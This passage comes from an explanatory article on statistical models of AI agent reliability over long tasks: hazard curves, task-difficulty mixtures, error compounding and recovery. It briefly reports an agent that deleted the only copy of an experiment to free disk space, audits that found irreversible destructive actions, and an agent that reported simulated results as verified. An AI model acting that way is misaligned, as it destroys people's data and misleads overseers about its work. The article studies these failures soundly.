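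Errors in the human times also lower κ. If two tasks each take two hours but METR lists one at six hours and the other at forty minutes, they end up far apart on the chart, which makes the fitted curve too shallow. To estimate this effect, METR added extra noise to the task lengths, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. For Opus 4.6, the correction cut the Weibull 50% horizon by 39%, to 6 hours 49 minutes, and raised the 80% horizon by 9%, to 1 hour 14 minutes. Those figures imply that κ rises from about 0.5 to about 0.66, so noise in the human times could explain about a third of the gap between this agent and a constant hazard. METR stresses that the correction is very uncertain. Differences in difficulty among tasks of equal length can lower κ further, because averaging constant hazards of different sizes gives a hazard that falls over time.

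Ord could not explain why Opus 4.5 had an excellent 50% horizon but only an average 80% one. A κ closer to humans' would have explained this perfectly, but the model's estimated κ was similar to other agents'. He suspects that the data for any single model are too noisy to settle the matter. He was also unsure whether to prefer the Weibull or METR's curve, the log-logistic. The log-logistic fits slightly better, but he leans slightly towards the Weibull because he finds it more plausible before considering the fit. The Weibull's 99% horizon is only a twentieth as long as the log-logistic's, and Ord regards 99% horizons as deeply uncertain.

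The log-logistic curve also has a falling hazard whenever β is 1 or less. On very long tasks, its hazard is roughly β/t, so the risk per hour halves each time the length doubles. At κ = 0.6, the Weibull hazard falls by only 24% per doubling, so the log-logistic curve predicts higher success rates on very long tasks.

Researchers fitting these curves infer the "hazard at ten hours" by comparing tasks of different lengths, because METR's data show only whether an agent completed each task. None of them has directly observed how an agent's risk of failure changes from hour to hour.

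### Splines and task difficulty

In March 2026 METR compared its logistic curve with eleven alternatives, including the Weibull, curves that allow a 0.5% failure rate even on trivial tasks, and several with no fixed shape. For Opus 4.6, reasonable methods gave 50% horizons that differed by a factor of about 1.5 and 80% horizons that differed by a factor of 2. METR then left out one family of tasks at a time and tested how well each curve, fitted to the rest, predicted the results on that family. A logistic curve with the same β for every agent did best, though the Weibull and most of the other logistic versions did about as well.

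The choice of tasks affected the result at least as much as the choice of curve. When METR left out the publicly available tasks, about 15% of the suite, the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 dropped from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the drop came from a few machine-learning research tasks where the agent had done very well.

Drew Nguyen and Fithian questioned an assumption that the logistic and Weibull curves share, which is that multiplying a task's length by ten always makes it harder by the same amount. In their simpler model, the logarithm of an agent's odds of success is

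α − β f(log t),

where α is the agent's ability and f converts human time into difficulty for AI. Instead of a straight line, f is a spline, a smooth curve built from joined pieces, and it can never slope downwards. All 26 AI systems share the same f and the same β. METR had earlier tried a separate spline for each agent and found no improvement, probably because each spline then had too little data.

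The fuller model uses item-response theory, which exam designers use to estimate students' ability and questions' difficulty together. A task's difficulty combines f(log t) with adjustments for its family and for the task itself. The model also allows repeated runs of one agent on one task to resemble each other. If runs were independent, an agent would pass every run or fail every run on about 60% of tasks, but the actual figure was 83%. An evaluator therefore learns much less from six runs of one task than from one run of each of six tasks.

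Nguyen and Fithian tested their two models on task families left out of the fit. Both models were more accurate than the shared-β logistic on all 12 measures. Most of the gain came from agents with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest agents, the curves from all three models were nearly the same.

Because f is almost flat from 2 to 30 human minutes, extrapolating from short tasks can badly overestimate success on long ones. Suppose an agent passes 90% of 2-minute tasks and 88% of 30-minute tasks. A logistic curve through these two points predicts 86% success at five hours. If difficulty starts to climb at 30 minutes, with a β of 0.83 from there on, actual success will be only 52%. For an agent that works four times as fast as a person, the flat stretch covers episodes of about 30 seconds to 7.5 minutes. The company planning its database migration should leave out episodes this short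 when it estimates how quickly success falls.

The spline cannot show what happens beyond 30 hours, the longest task in the data. Nguyen and Fithian warn that f could become flat or steep again there, and that checks on a straight-line model would not detect either change.

An evaluator also has to decide whether a predicted success rate refers to a task of average difficulty for its length or to a random task of that length. The two definitions agree at 50% but can differ widely at 80%, because the hardest tasks pull the average success rate down. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, used another item-response model and put Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon at 21 minutes for a task of average difficulty but only 0.8 minutes for a random one. Moss first argued that METR's figure of 15 minutes described tasks of average difficulty and so overstated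 the agent's ability. Moss withdrew the claim that it described such tasks after commenters involved in METR's work replied that METR's curve includes every run on every task near a given length, which makes it closer to the figure for random tasks. One of the commenters, a statistician, had built a similar model and obtained 80% horizons for recent agents about twice METR's, so both the size and the direction of the correction depend on the model. A forecaster who doesn't know how hard the job is for its length needs the figure for random tasks.

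### From a 5-hour horizon to a 40-hour task

Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of five hours, close to METR's estimates for Opus 4.5, and someone wants to know how likely it is to complete a 40-hour task. The task is eight times as long as the horizon.

- With a constant hazard, the chance is 2^(−8), or 0.4%.
- With a Weibull curve and κ = 0.6, 8^0.6 is 3.48, and 2^(−3.48) is 9%.
- The log-logistic curve needs a value of β. Giving it the same slope as the Weibull at the median means setting β to 2 × ln 2 × 0.6, or 0.83. Since 8^0.83 is about 5.6, the chance is 1/6.6, or 15%.

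The same formulas give the rest of the table.

| | Constant hazard | Weibull, κ = 0.6 | Log-logistic, β = 0.83 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Success on a 1-hour task | 87% | 77% | 79% |
| Success on a 5-hour task | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Success on a 10-hour task | 25% | 35% | 36% |
| Success on a 40-hour task | 0.4% | 9% | 15% |
| Success on a 288-hour task | Practically zero | 0.04% | 3% |
| 80% horizon | 97 minutes | 45 minutes | 57 minutes |
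| 99% horizon | 4 minutes 21 seconds | 16 seconds | 1 minute 12 seconds |

The ranking changes at the 99% horizon. A constant hazard gives the worst forecast for the 40-hour task but by far the longest 99% horizon. Its curve is the steepest around the median, so success stays close to 100% on short tasks and drops close to zero on long ones. The log-logistic gives the best forecast for the 40-hour task and the second-longest 99% horizon.

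For tasks of one to ten hours, the Weibull and log-logistic curves differ by at most about 2.4 percentage points. Telling them apart using only one-hour tasks would take roughly two thousand independent tasks. A 72-hour run at four times human speed is equivalent to 288 hours of human work, and at that length the curves' forecasts differ by a factor of about 90. Their 99% horizons differ by a factor of about five here. The factor is about twenty in Ord's comparison because it fits each curve separately to real data, which also gives them different slopes.

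### Choosing or averaging the curves

The choice between the Weibull and the log-logistic hardly matters for task lengths well inside the tested range. A logistic curve with a shared β is a reasonable default because it did best in METR's comparison and is easy to fit. With many agents and a few hundred tasks, a shared spline is better, particularly for agents whose horizons fall in or near the flat stretch.

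Good scores in these comparisons are weak evidence that a curve can forecast beyond the tested range. METR's comparison and Nguyen and Fithian's both held out families of tasks but kept other tasks of similar length, so they tested how well the curves predict success at lengths the data already covers. A better test for a 40-hour forecast is to hold out the longest tasks, fit each curve to the shorter ones, and score its predictions on the longest.

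If no curve clearly fits best, the evaluator can average their predicted success rates. Equal weights on the three curves give a success rate of about 8% for the 40-hour task. The constant-hazard curve probably deserves less weight, given the evidence that κ is below 1. Giving it 10% and the other two 45% each raises the average to about 11%. The evaluator should average the success rates at each length, not the horizons. Averaging the three 99% horizons gives 1 minute 56 seconds, mostly because of the constant-hazard curve, and at that length the Weibull curve predicts a failure rate of more than 3%. Averaging the success rates with equal weights and then finding where the average reaches 99% gives about 50 seconds.

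Any average should be given with the full range, here 0.4% to 15%. When a failure would have serious consequences, it is safer to plan with the most pessimistic curve that still fits the data. That may be the constant-hazard curve for long tasks, and it will usually be the Weibull curve for very high reliability on short tasks.

The company cannot estimate κ or β from episodes that all last one hour, but it could borrow the values from the table. If every curve passes through 99% success at one hour, the predicted chance of success over 72 hours is 48% with a constant hazard, 74% with the log-logistic and 88% with the Weibull (κ = 0.6). The Weibull prediction is now the highest because the curves meet at one hour instead of at the median. But this value of κ comes from comparing separate tasks. If it is low mainly because METR's suite mixes easy tasks with hard ones, the company has no reason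 to expect its own migration to become safer as the weekend goes on.

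## Separating hard tasks from long tasks

A Weibull shape (κ) below 1 can arise because an agent becomes more reliable as it works, or because some tasks are much harder than others. In the second case, the agent fails the hard tasks early, so the runs still going after a few hours are mostly on easy ones. The hazard rate across all runs then falls, even if the agent's risk of failure on each task never changes.

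### Proschan's air conditioners

The standard example is Proschan (2000), *Theoretical Explanation of Observed Decreasing Failure Rate*, a reprint of a 1963 paper that analysed the times between failures of the air-conditioning systems in a fleet of jets. In the pooled data, the failure rate seemed to fall the longer a system had been running. But each aircraft had a constant failure rate, and the rates differed between aircraft. Proschan explained the pattern with a theorem that any mixture of constant failure rates has a failure rate that falls or, if all the rates are equal, stays constant.

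The proof is short for two kinds of task. Let the agent have a constant hazard a on one kind and b on the other, and let π be the first kind's share of the runs that have not yet failed. The pooled hazard is the average over those runs:

h = πa + (1 − π)b.

The kind with the higher hazard drops out faster, so π changes at the rate −π(1 − π)(a − b). Multiplying by (a − b) gives the rate of change of the pooled hazard:

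h′ = −π(1 − π)(a − b)².

This is negative as long as both kinds are present and a differs from b. Vaupel and Yashin (1985) point out in *Heterogeneity's Ruses* that the pooled hazard approaches that of the more robust group. Their example is released prisoners, whose rate of reoffending declines with time since release. That could happen without any individual's risk changing, if some former prisoners have reformed and others have not.

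*Christmas, the perfect time to read up on the failure statistics* (2013), a physicist's blog post from the University of Surrey, recommends plotting the pooled failure times to see whether they curve upwards from an exponential, a quick check based on Proschan's result. The check works only if each unit's own hazard is known to be constant. Nobody knows whether this is true of AI agents, so an upward curve could mean that the tasks differ, that the risk falls during each run, or both.

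### A worked example

Suppose an agent has a hazard of 0.02 per hour on half its tasks and 0.5 per hour on the other half. These are continuous rates, so they correspond to a 2% and a 39% chance of failing within an hour. Average success on one-hour tasks is

½(e^(−0.02) + e^(−0.5)) = 79%.

Someone who sees only this figure and assumes a constant hazard will predict 0.79 to the power 24, or 0.4%, for a 24-hour task. The true average is

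½(e^(−0.48) + e^(−12)) = 31%,

and nearly all of it comes from the easy half.

| Hours | Easy tasks' share of surviving runs | Pooled hazard per hour | Runs with no failure yet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | 0.26 | 100% |
| 1 | 62% | 0.20 | 79% |
| 4 | 87% | 0.08 | 53% |
| 8 | 98% | 0.03 | 44% |
| 24 | Practically 100% | 0.02 | 31% |

A Weibull curve through the results at one hour and 24 hours has a κ of 0.51. That is a little below Hamilton's estimates for AI agents, although this agent never becomes more reliable at anything.

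The 31% success rate is an average over easy 24-hour tasks, which have a 62% chance of success, and hard ones, which have practically none. The average is useful to someone planning a hundred varied jobs, but a company with one job needs to know whether that job is easy or hard. The first few hours help it tell, since a run that has lasted eight hours without failing is almost certainly on an easy task. But the agent is no better in hour nine than in hour one, so replacing it with a fresh copy that had the same files and notes would not raise the risk of failure.

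The example also assumes that a task is easy or hard all the way through. If each hour instead had an even chance of being easy or hard, independently of the other hours, the agent would succeed 79% of the time in each hour and 0.4% of the time over 24 hours, as the simple extrapolation predicts. Real jobs probably fall in between, because a difficult codebase stays difficult throughout the job while the individual pieces of work vary in difficulty.

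Pooling can even hide a rising hazard. Gurland and Sethuraman (1994) show in *How Pooling Failure Data May Reverse Increasing Failure Rates* that the pooled hazard falls whenever the spread between the groups' hazards, π(1 − π)(a − b)², is larger than the average rate at which those hazards are rising. In one of their examples, 70% of the units wear out with age and 30% have a low constant hazard. The pooled hazard starts to fall while half of the units that wear out are still working.

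The agent in the worked example can be changed in the same way, so that its hazard on every task rises during the run. With a κ of 1.2, its risk per hour nearly doubles between hour one and hour 24. One-hour success is still 79%, but 24-hour success drops to 20%. A single Weibull curve through those two points has a κ of 0.61, close to the typical estimate for real agents. A κ of about 0.6 in pooled data is therefore compatible with an agent that gets steadily worse as it works.

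### Evidence that agents face such mixtures

Tasks of the same length seem to vary greatly in difficulty for agents. METR looked at how GPT-5, which has a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, did on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours. It succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had an even chance on each task, six runs of a task would all succeed or all fail only about 3% of the time.

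"Every time" here means only a handful of runs. An agent with a 90% chance of passing a task will pass six runs out of six 53% of the time, so some tasks in the top third may still carry a substantial risk of failure. Some tasks in the bottom third could be broken or need more tokens than the test allowed. METR's reviewers check for both problems.

Nguyen and Fithian's data also showed that repeated runs tend to agree, and their fuller model represents this with a number ρ, the correlation between two runs of the same agent on the same task. Suppose the model predicts an average success rate of 50% for an agent on tasks of a certain difficulty. It draws a separate chance of success for each task from a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1, rather than assuming 50% for every task. Each run of a task then passes or fails independently with that task's chance, so the number of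 passes follows a beta-binomial distribution. As ρ rises from near 0 to near 1, the chances move from close to 50% to nearly all close to 0% or 100%, and repeated runs go from often disagreeing to almost always agreeing.

If an agent's average success rate is p, one pass raises the expected chance that the next run on the same task passes from p to p + ρ(1 − p). Assuming six runs per task and an average success rate of 50%, GPT-5's results imply a ρ of roughly 0.7 for an evaluator who knows only a task's length. One pass would then raise the chance of another from 50% to 85%, and six runs of one task would give about as much information about the average success rate as 1.3 runs of different tasks. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) also used a beta-binomial model for one of its alternative curves, but fixed ρ at 0.1. At that value, six runs of a task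 would all pass or all fail only 9% of the time when the average success rate is 50%.

Nguyen and Fithian's own ρ measures something narrower than this 0.7. Their model already gives each task a difficulty shared by all agents, so ρ covers only what that shared difficulty doesn't explain, such as a task being unusually hard for one agent but not for others.

The set of hard tasks also changes from one AI model to the next. Of the 34 public tasks in METR's suite, Claude Opus 4.5 passed 28 in every run and failed three in every run. Of those three, Opus 4.6 passed one in every run and another in 83% of runs. An evaluator therefore can't reuse an old model's list of impossible tasks for a new one.

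### Each task has only one length

Repeated runs show that tasks differ, but not how the risk of failure changes during a run. Proschan had a series of failure times for each aircraft, but METR's data has only one length for each task and one result for each run. Even a thousand runs of a two-hour task would therefore give only one point on its survival curve. If the agent failed every run, we still couldn't tell whether it made its fatal mistakes early or late.

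Ten-hour tasks may also cover different subjects from two-hour ones, or have vaguer instructions or harder individual steps. METR notes that the results depend heavily on which kinds of task happen to be common at a given length. A few machine-learning tasks, for example, accounted for much of Opus 4.6's long horizon.

In the worked example, the estimate of κ depends on which tasks the suite contains. Suppose half of the one-hour tasks are easy, as before, but only a tenth of the 24-hour tasks are. The same agent's success rate at 24 hours then drops from 31% to 6%, and the estimate of κ rises from 0.51 to 0.78.

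A statistical model with task-level effects, such as Nguyen and Fithian's fuller one, can correct part of this. It predicts success on a new task by averaging over the range of likely difficulties. In the worked example, this gives 31% success at 24 hours, while using only the average hazard of 0.26 per hour would give 0.2%. But the model still can't show whether ten-hour tasks are harder because they are longer or because they are a different kind of work.

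### Making the same task longer

To separate length from difficulty, an evaluator has to give the agent the same task at several lengths. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) tried this in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* with a benchmark called HORIZON. They measured length by the fewest actions an ideal agent would need, which is eight for finding and buying wireless headphones under $200. They lengthened operating-system and database tasks by inserting steps the agent could not skip, such as permission checks or filtering operations. They lengthened web and simulated-robot tasks by joining several independent tasks into one.

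The study covers more than 3,100 runs on over 700 tasks, using versions of GPT-5 and Claude 4. As tasks were extended, success usually held steady or declined gradually at first, then dropped sharply. It collapsed after very few extensions on web tasks and fell steeply almost at once on robot tasks, but held up longer on operating-system and database tasks. A sharp drop suggests a rising hazard, the opposite of what METR's pooled data seem to show.

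The researchers say that length is the main thing that varies between adjacent levels, because each set of tasks contains all the tasks from the level below. But each set also adds longer tasks, which may be harder for other reasons. The steps inserted to lengthen a task add conditions and decisions, which make it more complicated. When tasks are joined together, success would fall steeply even if working for longer had no effect on the agent. If an agent always fails a third of the original tasks, a random combination of three avoids all of those only 30% of the time, and a combination of five only 13%. HORIZON is therefore better evidence that success falls as tasks get longer than that length itself is the cause.

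Zhao's experiments controlled the steps more tightly by comparing identical opening steps in a short and a long version of one task. A company could do something similar with its database migration by having the agent move 5, 20 and 80 tables of the same type, with the same tools and nearly identical instructions. It should shuffle the tables, since otherwise the hardest ones might always come last and make the agent seem to get worse with time. It should also record when each fatal mistake happened so that it can calculate a hazard rate for each hour.

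The cause of a failure can also help separate difficulty from length. HORIZON sorts failures into seven types and treats three as mainly confined to long runs: forgetting an instruction, building on earlier mistakes, and losing information that no longer fits in memory. An agent that wrongly assumes every table has a creation date could fail in a one-hour episode. But a short test might miss the failure of an agent that is told never to touch the payments tables and much later proposes deleting one of their indexes. Wang and colleagues used a language model to label the failures, and when checked on 40 of them, it agreed closely with a human annotator (0.84 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Two human experts agreed less, at 0.61, so the boundaries between the types are not sharp.

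### Rerunning the failures

Evaluators should report how many tasks the agent always passed, sometimes passed and always failed, along with the number of runs per task. An agent with a 50% success rate might pass every task about half the time, or it might reliably pass half the tasks and fail the rest, and a user would treat these two agents very differently.

The agent failed to complete the task in 3 of the company's 300 one-hour episodes. If each episode was a different task, these results are equally consistent with two explanations that predict very different chances of success on the 72-hour migration. In the first, every task carries a 1% risk of failure per hour, and the chance of success is 48%, as the compounding-error model predicts. In the second, the agent always fails on a certain 1% of tasks and never fails on the others. If the migration is a random task and stays the same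 kind throughout, its chance of success is then 99%.

The easiest way to learn more is to rerun each of the 3 failed tasks six times. If the agent passes most of the reruns, the original failures were largely bad luck and 48% is the more sensible forecast. If it fails all 18, the company should find out what the tasks have in common, which might be something like converting an old date format. If the migration includes that conversion, the agent will probably fail, and neither 48% nor 99% is a reasonable forecast until the company fixes the problem or gives that part of the work to a person.

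## Testing whether one error makes the next more likely

Rerunning failed tasks helps separate bad luck from hard tasks, but it can't show whether one mistake in a run led to others. The compounding-error model assumes this never happens, but it could in at least two ways.

An agent can imitate its own errors, which is called self-conditioning, because a language model continues the text in its context and that text now contains wrong answers. An agent can also build on its errors. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* (Wang et al.) describes agents that reuse a wrong table or a plan based on a misdiagnosis as if it were sound, then patch individual results without rechecking the assumption behind them. Clearing the agent's context would stop the imitation, but the agent could still build on the wrong table because it would remain on disk.

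### Planting errors in the history

Sinha and colleagues tested for imitation with their running-total task, in which the model only has to carry out a plan it is given. They marked a turn as correct if the model updated its own previous total correctly, even when that total was already wrong. A single mistake therefore counts as one error and doesn't make every later turn count as wrong.

Accuracy could have fallen during the run because the context was getting longer or because it was filling up with mistakes. To tell the two apart, the researchers replaced the model's past answers with artificial ones with a chosen error rate, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy was lower than at the start even when the history had no errors, so a longer context lowers accuracy somewhat by itself. Accuracy fell further as the researchers added more errors to the history.

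Larger models stayed accurate over more turns, but they were no better at coping with earlier errors. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and the largest Qwen3 model, all with more than 200 billion parameters, were nearly perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history, but got worse as the share of planted errors rose. Sinha and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at picking up any pattern in their context, including a pattern of mistakes.

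Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering, however, were about as accurate at turn 100 when their earlier answers were all wrong as when they were all correct. Training that rewards correct answers may have weakened their tendency to continue a pattern. The models also worked out each turn without referring back to their earlier answers.

Two simpler remedies had mixed results. Keeping only the last few turns in the context helped, but a running total is an unusual task because it doesn't require the older turns. Asking Gemma 3 models to recheck their past totals helped until the extra text filled their context. The Qwen3 reasoning models gained almost nothing from rechecking, partly because they made arithmetic errors while doing it.

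In a follow-up, *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had one of the same models, Qwen3-8B without reasoning, process a ledger one record at a time and number each record. Without interference, the model made no counting errors in 8,000 steps. Serval then changed one of its past answers to make the count ten too high. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the wrong number and never corrected it. When Serval put a reminder of the true count before every later message, all 20 runs returned to the right number within two steps.

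Serval's finding that a single wrong value can persist indefinitely does not quite replicate Sinha and colleagues' result. The model kept adding one correctly, so under their scoring it made no new errors. Its behavior is closer to building on an error than to imitating one.

Other experiments, mostly on small models, give more direct evidence that models imitate errors in their context. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) found that a small coding model scored 6.1 percentage points lower when shown its own failed program than when starting afresh. Showing it solutions to other tasks did not lower its score, so the extra text alone did not explain the drop. The gap disappeared in a model with 7 billion parameters. In *Feedback That Backfires* (2026), a record of a failed tool call made six models with under 2 billion parameters more likely to repeat the call, and marking the call as failed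 increased the effect slightly. *Pigeonholing* (2026) tested seven open-weight models on multiple-choice science questions after wrong answers had appeared in the conversation. More than 75% of the models' wrong choices repeated one of those answers.

### Reasoning helps, but not always

In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) showed 11 reasoning models one or two failed solutions to a problem and asked them to check each one before solving the problem themselves. On competition mathematics, the accuracy of most open-weight models fell by 10 to 20 percentage points. Qwen3-32B, from the family that ignored wrong totals in the earlier experiment, dropped from 65% to 41% on one set of problems after seeing a single failed solution. Telling models that the solution was wrong did not restore their accuracy. GPT-5 was much more robust, with results ranging from a 1-point gain to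 a 6-point loss across four sets.

The two experiments differ in how useful the old answer looks. In the running-total task, a reasoning model has little reason to study its past mistakes. In the arithmetic puzzle, a failed solution to the same problem contains ideas that seem worth reusing, and Cheng and colleagues found that new attempts stayed close in structure to the failed ones. An agent debugging its own code is in much the same position as a model retrying the puzzle. However, *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that reasoning models often reach the right answer even after researchers insert an error into their reasoning.

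### What happens after a mistake in real runs

The largest study of errors in realistic work is *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026). The researchers examined 2,518 agent runs in software engineering, computer use (tasks in a command-line terminal) and biology, and released many of them as a benchmark called TRAVERSE. They count a step as an error if it commits the agent to something, is wrong given what the agent knew at the time, and leads away from a solution. Every step in the software engineering and computer use runs has a label.

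| | Software engineering | Computer use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Next step is wrong after a correct step | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Next step is wrong after a wrong step | 40.4% | 58.1% |
| Average share of steps that are wrong | 4.3% | 10.9% |
| Runs with no labelled error | 54% | 55% |
| Runs with an error that still solved the task | 72% | 19% |

Across all three kinds of work, agents solved the task in 30.5% of the runs that contained a mistake. That average is a poor guide to any particular job, because about three quarters of those runs came from computer use, where agents seldom recover. In software, tests and error messages expose many mistakes and confirm the repairs. When Rahman and colleagues separated the kinds of work, noticing a mistake made almost no difference to recovery. Software agents recovered 76% of the time whether or not they acknowledged the error in their reasoning, while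 computer-use agents recovered 18% of the time when they acknowledged it and 16% when they didn't. Recovery in the company's migration would therefore depend on how much feedback the new database gives.

Some passing runs also did damage. One agent ran out of disk space, deleted the largest directory it could find, and went on to solve its task. The directory held the only copy of a long-running experiment. A safety audit by a language model flagged 65 unsafe actions across all the runs. None was necessary for the task, and 75% were irreversible. Depending on which of two models did the audit, between 3 and 14 solved runs (roughly 0.3% to 1.2%) contained an irreversible destructive act. Counting errors would have missed 54% of the 65 unsafe actions, because the step labels mark them as correct, and a keyword search would have missed 77%.

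*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines the timing of failures in 1,794 coding-agent runs on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. In each failed run, annotators marked the decisive error, the point of no return (after which the agent never got back on course) and the first visible sign of trouble. The median failed run had 27 steps. The median position was step 7 for the decisive error, about step 12 for the point of no return and about step 16 for the first visible sign. In one run, the agent's command to enter a code repository failed without a message. The agent assumed the command had worked and built a whole website in the wrong directory. It found out 21 steps later, when it tried to save the work.

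In 71% of successful runs, the agent recovered from at least one error. Successful and failed runs showed signs of error about equally often, but agents responded to at least one sign in 92% of successful runs and 37% of failed ones.

These figures are hard to compare with those in TRAVERSE, where only 23% of solved computer-use runs contained an error. Both studies used Terminal-Bench and many of the same models, but their annotators probably counted different things as errors. Annotators using a looser definition count more errors and more recoveries, so an evaluator has to use the same definition for the error rate and the recovery rate.

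*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* covers only failed runs. Wang and colleagues traced 95 of them, all by teams of agents, back to the earliest fault that led to the failure. The median fault came 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, something the agents had seen or written contradicted the mistake before the end, but in 88% of those no agent acted on it. In one run, an agent noted that its distances were "simulated" and still reported the results as verified. Agents or tools flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but no response fully removed the mistaken belief or faulty data.

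That last result is less bad than it sounds, because the study includes only failed runs and looks for a fault that survived to the end. Successful repairs could hardly appear, so the study can't provide a recovery rate. A language model did the annotation without a human check of agreement, although in the runs that already had a human label, its choice was within one step of that label 59% of the time.

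Early errors don't show that the hazard rate falls during a run either. Agents often continue long after the fatal error, and the extra steps make that error appear earlier as a fraction of the run's length.

### Separating dependence from difficulty

The jump from 3.0% to 40.4% in the software runs could occur without errors causing more errors if some tasks are much harder than others. Suppose an agent gets 1% of steps wrong on 92% of tasks and 50% wrong on the other 8%, and that within each task the steps are independent. If an evaluator pools all the steps, the next step is wrong 3.1% of the time after a correct step and 41% of the time after a wrong one, because wrong steps usually come from hard tasks.

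The share of error-free runs helps distinguish the two explanations. Software runs in the study averaged 30 steps. If dependence between errors alone explained the figures, about 40% of 30-step runs would have no error, compared with 68% if the mixture of easy and hard tasks alone explained them. The actual share is 54%, which suggests that both contribute. In computer use, dependence alone would give about 18% but the actual share is 55%, so differences between tasks probably matter more there. This check is rough because runs vary in length and some failed runs have no labelled error.

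A better method is to compare steps within a single run. Lee (2026), in *Capable but Unreliable*, used runs from tasks that the same model had both passed and failed. For each task, Lee listed the tools that appeared in more than half of the successful runs and treated any other tool as a departure from the usual path. One departure raised the chance that the next call would also be a departure by 22.7 percentage points, compared with an overall rate of 18.1%. Because the comparison is within runs, a harder task can't explain the increase. However, using an unusual tool isn't necessarily a mistake, and some legitimate subtasks need the same unusual tool several times in a row.

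Lee also found that failed and successful runs used similar tools until at least halfway through, and concluded that agents gradually drift off course rather than fail because of one early mistake. This seems to contradict Zhao and colleagues, who found early errors, but Lee's measure would miss an error such as building a website in the wrong directory, because the agent uses the same tools in either directory.

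*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) raises the same problem for software that predicts failures while an agent is working. A predictor tested on many tasks at once may have learned only which tasks are hard. The paper therefore compares repeated attempts by one model at one task.

### When dependence helps and when it hurts

Take the software figures at face value, as if every run had the same rates. If a is the error rate after a correct step and b the rate after a wrong one, the long-run average error rate is

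e = a / (a + 1 − b) = 0.030 / 0.626 = 4.8%.

If a is the chance of an error after a correct step, a run of N steps that starts cleanly has no errors with probability (1 − a)^N, which is 40% for 30 steps. If errors occurred independently at the same average rate, e, the probability would be (1 − e)^N, or 23%. Clustering also makes any series system (one that works only if every part works) more likely to work, as long as each part is more likely to work if the earlier ones did.

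Khanal and colleagues' claim that correlation makes long runs fail faster can still be right for agents that survive single errors. Suppose an agent fails only if it gets three steps in a row wrong. If 4.8% of steps go wrong, this would happen in 0.3% of 30-step runs when errors are independent and in about 12% when they cluster. Clustering also makes retrying less useful, because the chance that a step and the next attempt are both wrong rises from 0.2% to 1.9%. The same problem affects several agents that share a weakness.

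Comparing runs with the same average error rate also makes dependence look less harmful than it is, because self-conditioning adds errors rather than rearranging a fixed number of them. For an agent whose errors occur independently at a 3.0% rate, raising the error rate to 40.4% after each mistake leaves the chance of an error-free run at 40% but increases the average error rate to 4.8%. This kind of dependence never improves the agent's chance of success, and it lowers that chance whenever the agent needs to recover from a mistake.

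### A model with three states

A simple forecast can allow for both lasting errors and recovery by putting the agent in one of three states. It is clean if no mistake is affecting its work, contaminated if one is, and failed if it can no longer complete the task. At each step, a clean agent becomes contaminated with probability a. A contaminated agent recovers with probability r, fails with probability f, or stays contaminated. If c and x are the probabilities of being clean and contaminated after n steps, then one step later they are

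c′ = (1 − a)c + rx

x′ = ac + (1 − r − f)x.

The run starts with c = 1 and x = 0, and the chance that it has survived is c + x. The table uses an entry rate (a) of 0.03 and a failure rate (f) of 0.05.

| Recovery per step (r) | Contaminations that end in failure | Survival at 20 steps | Forecast for 200 steps from the 20-step result | Survival at 200 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 9% | 95% | 62% | 60% |
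| 0.05 | 50% | 86% | 21% | 9% |
| 0 | 100% | 82% | 14% | 0.6% |

At 20 steps, the survival rates of agents that recover quickly and slowly differ by only 10 percentage points. At 200 steps, the fast-recovering agent usually survives and the slow one seldom does. The fourth column shows the survival rate that the compounding-error model predicts from the 20-step result, which is nearly right when recovery is fast but far too high when it is slow. Every episode starts clean, so the agent can't fail on the first step, and the hazard rate rises as more of the surviving runs become contaminated. It levels off within a few steps if recovery is fast, but keeps rising for much of a 20-step episode if recovery is slow.

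Pooled data may not show this rise, because differences between tasks push the hazard rate down.

Starting from 9% survival in the model, halving the entry rate raises survival to 27%, while doubling the recovery rate to 0.1 raises it to 18%. The model therefore doesn't support, as a general rule, Rahman and colleagues' conclusion that reliability depends less on making fewer errors than on catching the first one. Which change is better to pursue depends on how much work each takes.

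The model also treats all contaminations as alike, so those that end in recovery should last as long as those that end in failure. Zhao and colleagues found that a decisive error typically became irreversible after one step, while successful recoveries took five. Since some errors seem to be fatal almost at once, an evaluator can add a direct transition from the clean state to the failed state, which is also the right way to model harmful acts that nobody can undo.

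### Estimating the rates from short episodes

Each rate is a count of events divided by the number of steps on which the event could have happened.

- The entry rate is the number of times the agent becomes contaminated, divided by the number of clean steps.
- The recovery rate is the number of times it becomes clean again, divided by the number of contaminated steps.
- The failure rate is the number of times it passes the point of no return, also divided by the number of contaminated steps.

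If an episode ends while the agent is contaminated, its contaminated steps still belong in the totals, because leaving them out would make recovery look faster than it is.

The labels have to describe the state of the work, not just the latest action. In the software runs, the step after a wrong one was correct about 60% of the time, but this is not the recovery rate, because an agent can take a sensible step while in the wrong directory. To test whether a run can still recover, an evaluator can save the agent's files and context, restart several copies from that point, and see whether any of them recovers.

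Labelling every step by hand is slow, and language models can't yet do it reliably. Rahman and colleagues tested six models, and the best found the exact first mistake in 27% of failed software runs and 32% of failed computer-use runs. A small model they trained for this task did better.

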